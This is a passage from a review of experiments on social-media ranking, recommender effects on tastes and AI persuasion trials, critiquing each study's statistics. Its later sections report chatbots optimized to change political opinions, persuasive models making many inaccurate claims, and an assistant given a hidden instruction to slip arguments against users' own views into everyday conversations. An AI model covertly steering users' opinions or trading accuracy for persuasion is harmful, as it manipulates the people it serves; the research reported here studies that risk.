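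The polarization result is marked as statistically significant, but its p-value of about 0.02 would not survive a strict correction for the ten main outcomes. The decline in reported experience would survive it, with a p-value of about 0.002. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of that decline. Both added posts to people's feeds from accounts they did not follow, and people may have found those posts unpleasant or less meaningful.

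### Time on each platform

Stray and colleagues report that the five rankings together reduced daily time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, and increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds. They argue that a platform's existing algorithm may not maximize time spent there, so a ranking with social benefits need not cost the company anything.

The exact figures need checking because the supplement gives almost identical numbers for all five rankings together and for the two bridging rankings alone, although the first analysis uses far more data. A simple average of the five separate estimates shows changes in the same directions, but the increase on X is only 0.13 minutes a day, less than half the reported increase. The decreases are 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. Diverse Approval instead reduced time on X by half a minute a day and left time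 on Facebook and Reddit about the same.

### Desktop use, dropout and pooling

The extension changed feeds only in a desktop browser. Participants had to do at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer, so some may have seen the ordinary feed 70 percent of the time. Active desktop use averaged only around ten minutes a day across the three platforms. In the earlier trial on X, people had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though half spent less than 20.

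The treatment was also shorter than the six-month study. The two bridging rankings began on September 6. Because of technical delays, the other three began in early October on X and Reddit and on October 21 on Facebook. By the January survey, people had used the new rankings for about three to four months. The polarization estimate also uses the survey before the election, when some people's Facebook feeds had been changed for only a week or two.

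About 17,100 people installed the extension, but little more than half kept it for a week. The new rankings can't have caused those early departures, because everyone had the ordinary feed for at least the first 14 days. The departures still affect whom the results describe, and so does the recruitment, since only 3.7 percent of the people who completed the screening questions ended up in the sample.

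Dropout from the later surveys could bias the comparison. The researchers collected 16,823 responses to the first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third. Of the final sample, 53 percent completed at least one of the later surveys. Completion rates in the treated and comparison groups differed by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the trial that took ChatGPT away. Similar rates make serious bias less likely but don't rule it out, because the rankings could have affected which people dropped out without changing how many did.

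Stray and colleagues had planned to combine the five rankings, which gave them a better chance of detecting a small effect. But the combined figure is an average across five different changes, and no user saw an average of the five feeds. The separate estimates are too imprecise to show which ranking worked best. The two that reached significance may be higher than the others partly by chance, since the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

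All five estimates point toward less polarization, which the researchers take as a sign that many kinds of change might work. But all five use the same comparison group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent estimates would give. If that group became more polarized for unrelated reasons, every ranking would appear to reduce polarization.

The effect may also depend on the platform. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, the estimate was −0.015 SD and not significant. But it stayed at −0.027 SD when the researchers excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, so heavy X users don't seem to explain the whole result.

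### Comparing the effects

The table shows the effect of each change on affective polarization or on feelings toward the other party.

| Change | Length of treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reshares removed | 3 months | No detectable effect |
| Like-minded sources reduced by a third | 3 months | No detectable effect |
| Political ads removed | 6 weeks | Effects above 0.043 SD ruled out |
| Hostile posts reduced by 91 percent | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer toward the other party |
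| Hostile posts increased by 23 percent | 7 days | 2.5 points colder toward the other party |
| Five new rankings, combined | Up to about 4 months | Polarization down by 0.027 SD, gap down by 1.5 points |

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point effect as similar to the 2.1-point effect in the trial on X, but theirs is a change in the gap between feelings toward the two parties, while the effect on X is a change in warmth toward the other party alone. If about half of the narrowing came from warmer feelings toward the other party, as the researchers' broader measures suggest, that warming was about 0.7 points, a third of the effect on X. A larger effect on X is not surprising, because that trial made a much stronger change to feeds, and its participants had more political feeds and used X only on the website.

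The results on ads and on the five rankings are also compatible, because the ad trial ruled out only effects above 0.043 SD and could have missed one of 0.027 SD. Targeted changes to a feed can probably reduce affective polarization a little. The evidence that the reduction lasts for months comes mainly from one trial, whose result was close to the threshold.

### Why small effects do not limit the influence of the whole feed

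Five rankings that changed only desktop feeds reduced polarization by about as much as leaving Facebook entirely did in 2020 (0.027 and 0.031 SD, respectively), though both estimates are uncertain and the years and participants differed. Changing part of a feed does not necessarily have a smaller effect than removing all of it. Leaving Facebook removes both posts that inflame people and posts that calm them, and those effects can cancel, while a ranking can remove mostly the inflammatory posts.

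The opposite can happen when several parts of a feed have the same effect. Suppose people see the same argument for building more housing in friends' posts, on a local news page and in ads, and any one of these is enough to raise their agreement from 50 to 56. Trials that remove only the friends' posts, only the news page or only the ads would each correctly find no effect, but removing all three would lower agreement by 6 points.

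In the notation of potential outcomes, these trials estimate the average of

Y(changed feed) − Y(ordinary feed),

while the current influence of the whole feed is

Y(ordinary feed) − Y(no feed).

The first expression does not include the outcome without a feed, so its size puts no limit on the second unless researchers assume how the two are related.

One such assumption is that influence grows in proportion to exposure. If so, extending the new rankings to the phone would raise the effect from 0.027 to 0.09 SD for someone who does 30 percent of their social media use on a computer. The trial on X is only a weak test of this assumption. If effects were proportional, a 23 percent increase in hostile posts would move feelings about a quarter as far as a 91 percent reduction, or roughly 0.5 points. The estimate for the increase was 2.5 points, but its interval includes 0.5. The assumption could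 also fail because a few hostile posts have most of the effect of many, so that even a large reduction would leave most of their influence in place.

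## Experiments on recommendations and tastes

A recommender can change what people consume, what they know about their options, and what they like. If a music app starts putting jazz albums on a man's home screen, he may play them because they are in front of him, which changes his consumption. A label predicting that he will give an album 4.5 stars may persuade him that it is worth an hour, which changes his information. His taste has changed only if, after some months, he enjoys jazz more than he would have without the app.

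Carroll and colleagues argue that training rewards recommenders for shifting preferences, which is a claim about taste. Platforms mostly record consumption, which can rise for any of the three reasons. To isolate taste, researchers would have to switch off the recommendations for everyone, wait, and then ask both groups to rate the same unlabeled tracks after hearing them. If a prediction or popularity count is still on the screen, the ratings may reflect that cue. People's choices after the recommendations stop are weaker evidence, because they may keep choosing jazz only because they now know some albums. None of the experiments below ran the full test, so their evidence on taste is indirect.

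### Songs with and without other people's choices

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs. A randomly chosen comparison group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided everyone else into eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in each world started at zero.

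In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the comparison group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. The inequality was greater in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. If the comparison group's downloads measure a song's quality, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

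An average across the worlds can hide this kind of influence. Suppose a song gets 3 percent of downloads in the comparison group, 5 percent in four of the worlds and 1 percent in the other four. Its average share across the worlds is 3 percent, so the average effect is zero even though other people's choices changed its share in every world.

Music Lab's comparison group never saw anyone else's choices, so it is free of the interference that affects holdout groups on real platforms. The download counts steered other participants toward certain songs and may have persuaded them that those songs were good. But downloads measure consumption, and each person took part only once, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's taste in music changed. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became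 real over time.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether seeing a predicted rating for a television program changes the rating people give it after watching. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a sitcom that none of them had seen. The researchers showed most of them a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five, presented as a recommender system's prediction of how they would rate the episode. A comparison group saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

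| When and how viewers saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before, from a system still "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

Predictions shown after the episode still moved ratings by about half a star, even though they couldn't change how much people had enjoyed watching it. Much of the effect therefore seems to arise when people turn a vague impression into a number of stars. Seeing the prediction beforehand might also change the enjoyment itself. The gap in ratings was 0.15 stars wider when people saw it first, but with about 30 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. The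 third row is consistent with this, although the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 could also be due to chance (interval for the difference about −0.2 to 1.1).

Their second experiment used a working recommender, which chose a show for each of 197 people. When the researchers raised the displayed prediction by 1.5 stars, people rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction. When they lowered it by 1.5 stars, people rated the show 0.12 stars below. The 3-star gap between the displayed predictions thus produced a gap of about half a star in the ratings. Showing the true prediction had no effect compared with showing none.

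This matters for any system that learns from ratings. Suppose a person would give a show 3 stars, but the system predicts 4.5 and displays that prediction. At the rate found in the second experiment, the person's rating rises to about 3.26. The system's error then appears to be 1.24 stars instead of 1.5, and the system learns from the inflated rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes the same problem and tests an algorithm that adjusts the affected ratings afterward.

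*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* found that randomly assigned song recommendations also affected how much people were willing to pay, even after accounting for their preferences. But people may have taken a recommendation as a sign of quality, which would be a change in their information rather than their tastes.

### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen showed all of them a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". In the treatment group, a model chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic information. The comparison group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.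 Because both groups received recommendations, the trial measured the effect of personalizing them.

Personalization increased podcast streams per user by 28.9 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have listened to any podcast. The researchers estimated that people who would have listened either way streamed slightly fewer podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues also measured how varied each person's listening was, using Shannon entropy:

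H = −Σ s ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's streams in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to a single category scores 0, and someone who splits their streams equally between two scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5 percent lower with personalized recommendations.

The researchers say this finding is not a causal effect on users, because personalization also changed who listened at all. It therefore does not show that personalization narrowed people's tastes. If personalization drew in people who tried one podcast and stopped, average variety among listeners would fall even if nobody's listening had narrowed. When the researchers included everyone and scored non-listeners as 0, personalization raised average variety.

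Personalized picks also seem to have affected what people streamed from other parts of the app. This could reflect a change in taste, but the shelf also disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so anyone who wanted another episode had to find it some other way. Like the accounts that people in the X experiment began to follow, a podcast can stay in someone's routine after the recommendation is gone. Holtz and colleagues cite a trial by Claussen and colleagues in which personalization on a news website narrowed people's reading, including in sections that weren't personalized. This is the closest of the recommender results to a shift in taste, but readers could have carried over a habit or something they had learned about the site, and the personalized sections were still there.

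### Films people had not yet seen

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate information from exposure, meaning the effect of simply bringing an option to someone's attention. They worked with MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three sets of 250:

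- The site could recommend films from one set, and surveys also asked about some of them.
- Films from another set appeared only in the surveys, which showed the title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give.
- The site neither recommended films from the remaining set nor asked about them.

The experiment therefore compares films rather than people. By the stricter of two measures of viewing, users watched 1.2 percent of the films in the untouched set over about six months, 1.4 percent of those in the survey-only set and 3.2 percent of those in the recommended set. These figures cover only the matched groups of films from which the site used at least one. The looser measure, based on when users rated a film, gives 1.2, 2.3 and 3.6 percent. Exposure from the survey accounts for a tenth of the total increase on the first measure and nearly half on the second. The rest isn't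 necessarily due to information, because the home page also gave recommended films more exposure than a survey did.

The surveys test more directly whether recommendations give users information. On average, a recommendation did not change how certain users were about a film or how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. It had a small effect when users had been unsure. Even for the most uncertain users, the published estimates imply that the gap between their expected rating and the site's prediction shrank by only about 0.06 stars. The true effect may be larger, because anyone a recommendation persuaded to watch the film no longer had an expectation to report. Recommendations also raised the chance that people opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.2 percent.

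In a newer version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that information matters more than exposure, and that recommendations work through beliefs particularly among less experienced users. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way to collect such beliefs regularly, which would let other researchers check how recommendations change them.

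This design can't detect a general change in taste. If recommendations made a user fonder of thrillers, that person would watch more thrillers from all three sets, and subtracting one set from another would cancel the change. The study's theory also assumes that a person's enjoyment of each film is fixed, and that recommendations change only which films the person considers and what they expect of them.

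Better information can help people satisfy tastes they already have. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) tested the effect of product ratings in an online experiment. Ratings helped consumers choose better when everyone agreed on which products were best. When tastes differed, unfiltered ratings did not help, but algorithmic recommendations or ratings filtered for the individual did. A developer who treated every difference from a group without recommendations as unwanted influence would wrongly include this benefit.

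### Choosing between AI and human support

OpenAI and MIT found no main effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness in their four-week ChatGPT trial. They also asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of the 981 participants on the first and last days. Participants could pick more than one option, so the percentages for AI and for a person can add up to more than 100.

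| Assigned conversation topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The last row is only a before-and-after comparison, because the trial had no group without ChatGPT. The trial randomized conversation topics. The share choosing AI rose by 12.8 percentage points more among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed non-personal ones, and by 10.7 points more among people who discussed whatever they liked. Both differences were significant after the researchers adjusted for starting preferences. Only the personal group differed significantly from the non-personal group in choosing a person.

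The groups already differed before the conversations began, which is a reason for caution. At that point, 31.6 percent of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large only once in several hundred trials. Uneven dropout is a likelier cause. Only about half of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey remained in the analysis, which excluded anyone who missed too many daily tasks. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group more often, and their preferences might not have shifted toward AI. Adjusting for starting preferences corrects only part of this problem.

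Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked with an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked with a stranger.

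Most of this 25-point gap seems to come from people who talked with a stranger and became more willing to talk to a person. In that group, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent. The AI group's preference barely changed, since about 68 percent had already preferred an AI before the conversation, according to the published counts. The questions before and after differed slightly, and no group went without a conversation, so the experiments can't show how much each kind of partner contributed to the gap.

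The laboratory results also suggest that people were learning what each partner was like. After talking with an AI, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected, whichever partner they had originally wanted. This new information could explain a new choice even if what people want from a confidant stayed the same. In the four-week trial, people who discussed personal matters had more chance to learn how supportive the AI was than people who discussed other subjects. Asking participants again after several weeks without a chatbot would show whether the new preference lasts, but a lasting preference could still rest on what they had learned. To detect a change in taste, researchers would also have to test whether people had come to value different things in a conversation, such as patience over shared experience.

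## Persuasion trials with AI

Persuasion trials use chatbots instructed to change people's views, unlike most of the systems in the experiments so far. The trials estimate a chatbot's influence in conversations arranged for that purpose. This differs from its influence in ordinary use, and a field experiment from November 2026 measured both in the same sample.

### The standard trial

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, describe a procedure that many other trials follow with small variations:

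1. Adults on a website for paid studies pass a short writing test and answer questions about themselves.
2. Each person receives a political issue at random, rates their agreement on three scales from 0 to 100, and explains their view in writing.
3. A random draw decides who talks with an AI that has instructions to argue for a set position. The comparison group has no persuasive conversation or, in many trials, has a placebo conversation on an unrelated topic.
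4. Those assigned to the AI exchange messages with it, for nine minutes on average in these trials.
5. Everyone answers the same three questions again.

The researchers then compare the two groups' final ratings, taking the first ratings into account:

final rating = a + b × first rating + τ × treated

Here "treated" is 1 for people who talked with the persuasive AI and 0 for the comparison group, and τ is the average effect. The comparison group is the baseline, not the first rating. The first rating makes the estimate more precise, because people who start at 80 mostly end near 80 whichever group they are in. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.9, accounting for the first would remove 81 percent of the variance in the second, and the trial would be as precise as one with about five times as many participants but no first rating.

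Someone who has just heard a case for building more housing can guess what the study is about when asked the same housing question again, and some people may raise their rating to be agreeable. A placebo conversation does not correct for this, because people in the placebo group heard no such case and feel no pressure to agree. The difference between the groups would therefore include the effect of that pressure.

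### Nineteen models and 707 issues

In the largest trials of this kind, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points toward the AI's position, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with that position, the average effect was 15.2 points.

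Some participants read a single 200-word message from the AI instead of talking with it. The message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added 2.9. A researcher who used the readers as the comparison group would find less than a third of the conversation's total effect. Likewise, two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points when compared directly, although both were far more persuasive than no conversation.

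The researchers also optimized some models for persuasion. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted change. For two openly available Llama models, this raised the effect by 2.3 points from a starting level of 7.3. Developers can evidently increase opinion change by rewarding a model for it, but this result doesn't show how much opinion change would occur as a side effect of rewarding approval.

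The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of its effect. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to work best had an average effect of 15.9 points. With these combinations, the AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation and 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate.

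### Election trials

Opinions about presidential candidates moved much less. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The trial ran from August 22 to November 2, 2024, and participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, support moved by about 2 to 3 points toward the chatbot's candidate. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point, but a point on a preference scale is not the same as a percentage point of the vote.

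The researchers varied both which candidate the chatbot supported and whether the conversation was about policies or the candidates' personal qualities. All four resulting groups heard a case for one of the candidates, so none served as a baseline without persuasion. Suppose the group with the Harris chatbot finished at 47 and the group with the Trump chatbot at 52. The 5-point gap is the combined effect of the two chatbots, so each could have moved people by 2.5 points, or one could have moved them by 5 and the other had no effect. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to measure each group's change from its first rating and assume that ratings would otherwise have stayed the same during the session, which is reasonable over a period of minutes.

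In a smaller trial with 501 people in Massachusetts, chatbots argued for or against a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The effects ranged from about 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup. The researchers also repeated the candidate trial in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved toward the candidate they had liked less.

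The reviewers whose reports *Nature* published with the paper, among them Vargiu and Nai, generally praised the trial but raised several objections. People who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than most voters. A supporter whose rating falls from 100 to 98 will almost certainly vote the same way. One reviewer also objected that the researchers had run more than 40 statistical models without correcting for the number of tests. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the result might not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).

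### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 trials compared AI with people skilled at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched each participant live with a human or an AI without saying which. The conversations covered ten British policy issues. The comparison group had a placebo conversation with ChatGPT-4o on a non-political topic.

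All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows each group's effect relative to the placebo conversation, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets, and the AI's lead over that group.

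| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It increased their persuasive effect by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5).

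Speed and length seem to account for the AI's lead. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect was the same as that of the coached debaters (difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The result applies to typed conversations between strangers. It may not extend to doorstep canvassing, where people talk instead of typing, or to persuasion by a friend, whom the listener already trusts.

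A separate experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the placebo group, people who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

### One message, a dialogue and a placebo

In the 2025 trials, a short written message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found something similar for conspiracy theories. In the second of its two experiments, 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers included only people who gave a rating of at least 50, and the average was about 81. One group then discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, another read a single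 reply from the model to their reasons for believing the theory, and the comparison group chatted with the model about the medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs.

| Group | Average fall in belief (points) | Started above 50 and ended below it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about the theory | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One tailored message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Placebo conversation | 1.4 | 1.5% |

The small fall in the placebo group is one reason to have such a group. The researchers selected people with high ratings, and some of those ratings were high partly by chance, so the average would tend to drop when the same people answered again (regression to the mean). A before-and-after comparison alone would have included those 1.4 points in the AI's effect. That error is small next to 14.6 points, but it would matter for an effect of 2 or 3 points.

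After adjustment for first ratings, the dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the placebo conversation did (interval 9.7 to 16.5), and the single message reduced it by 10.3 points more (6.9 to 13.7). The dialogue's estimated advantage over the message was 2.8 points, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.1 to 5.7). More people dropped out of the dialogue group (5.1 percent) than the message group (0.8 percent), but the effects remained large when the researchers assumed that the dropouts' beliefs had not changed.

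Their first experiment varied the AI's instructions. When the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary dialogue. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect, though the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more. This is some reason to think the election trial would have had a similar result if participants had not known the chatbot's purpose.

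### How much of the effect lasts

All these figures come from questions that people answered right after the conversation. Three of the trials contacted participants again later.

| Conversation | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British policy issues, 2025 trials | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Chatbot for Harris or Trump | 41 days | About 34% |
| AI on ten policy issues, 2026 trials | Median of 10 months | 14% |
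| Human persuaders on the same ten issues | Median of 10 months | 5% |

For the election trial, a third of the original shift is 0.7 to 1 point on the 100-point scale. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The interval for the AI implies that about 3 to 26 percent of the original effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this follow-up in advance, and about two thirds of the participants in the policy trials answered it, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The follow-up figures in the 2026 trials, like the original ones, are comparisons with the placebo group, so ordinary drift in opinion cancels out.

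These results suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect that had fallen to 39 percent after one month kept shrinking at the same rate, only about a hundredth of 1 percent would remain after ten months. The trials used different models and issues, so their results can't be treated as points on a single curve, but those differences probably don't account for the whole gap between that figure and 14 percent. Perhaps most people forget the arguments and return to their old view, while a few adopt a new one and keep it. A slight lasting change in everybody could produce the same average.

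The follow-up is also relevant to the worry that participants only tell researchers what the researchers seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness would be unlikely to last for months. That is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points could still have included some politeness along with real changes of opinion that later reversed.

One small trial found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments did not fade over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative. A chatbot then tried to shift their judgment of some acts, while for the rest, the control condition, it chatted about other matters. For acts that people had judged harshly, ratings on a nine-point scale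 were 0.50 points lower after the conversation and 0.67 lower two weeks later, which Teng and colleagues describe as a strengthening effect. But ratings in the control condition were also lower, by 0.03 and then 0.20. Subtracting those changes leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times, so it lasted but did not grow. Only 47 people returned for the second session, and two weeks is a short follow-up.

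### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In each of these trials, the researchers ensured that participants had a political conversation with the AI. People who use an assistant at home choose their own topics, which usually aren't political. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of giving an assistant in daily use a hidden instruction to persuade.

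They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, the people who signed up used it for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it. They could also bring along a summary of their preferences from whichever AI they already used. On August 4, 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

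- The stealth group, with 1,422 people, used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- The control group, with 1,106 people, used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The single-conversation group, with 632 people, also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

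For people with no opinion either way, the researchers chose the direction of the argument at random. They paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

The hidden instruction was for the assistant to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation and then add one or two sentences on basic income "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the addition fit. A second AI model checked these additions and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

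Basic income came up less often than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The assistant raised it in about 3.4 percent of the group's 92,308 conversations.

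In the final survey, people answered three questions about basic income on five-point scales. Everyone outside the single-conversation group then had a placebo chat about autumn, and all of them answered the questions again. About 81 percent of each group took part, so the experiment avoided the uneven dropout that weakened the trial of going without ChatGPT.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
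|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Everyone with the ordinary assistant | People with the placebo chat |
| Effect on the index | 0.034 SD (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no measure | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument. Velez and colleagues call the effect of the hidden argument statistically significant based on a preregistered one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the intended direction. The two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment, each with a single question on basic income, showed no detectable effect. The data are therefore consistent with a very small effect, though the true effect could plausibly be zero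 or twice the estimate.

### Rare arguments and weak ones

Two things could make the stealth effect so small. Many people never met the argument, and the argument may have done little to those who did. Dividing the effect by the share of people exposed separates the two:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD, or about 0.06 SD per exposed person

The estimate of 0.06 SD assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on the 40 percent whose assistant never mentioned basic income. The assumption would fail if, for instance, the instruction also influenced the assistant's answers about welfare or taxes in conversations that never named the policy. Part of the 0.034 SD would then come from that 40 percent, and 0.06 would be too high.

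Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation and get 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136). They count only conversations in which the assistant argued for its assigned side, and subtract the share of people for whom the ordinary assistant happened to do the same. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share of people who heard such an argument by 51 percentage points, so they divide by 0.51 instead of 0.60. Like the complier effect in the deactivation experiments, their figure is also valid only if the instruction never kept anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard.

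By either figure, the rarity of exposure explains the smaller part of the gap. Exposing everyone at the same strength would have raised the effect by a factor of 1.7, from 0.034 to about 0.06 SD. The open conversation would still have had about 6 times the effect of exposure, even though the average exposed person had between three and four conversations in which basic income came up.

The hidden arguments were short. Sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Arguments against the policy often began by acknowledging its benefits. In the conspiracy trial, a single AI message changed beliefs a great deal, but it answered the person's own stated reasons. In the hidden-argument conversations, the user had asked about something else, such as a budget or a job search, and could easily skip two sentences on social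 policy.

Timing also affects the comparison. People answered questions about basic income within minutes of the open conversation, whereas days or weeks had often passed since the last hidden argument. Among the 24 percent of respondents who had a suitable opening in the final 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD per exposed person. With a seven-day window, the figures were 0.059 and 0.087 SD. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these as causal effects, because people's own behavior during the trial determined who was in these groups. But the pattern is what one would expect if hidden arguments fade as other persuasion does. If the effect of the open conversation also shrank to a third within a month, it would be 0.12 SD, more than three times the stealth effect rather than ten times. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested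 this, but cancelled it because the first stealth result was so small.

They also report that people with more openings for the argument did not move further. They used conversations from before the trial to predict how often the assistant would find an opening with each person. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was about the same in both. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because even if the effect were proportional to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the experiment was not precise enough to detect a difference that small.

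### Users' reactions

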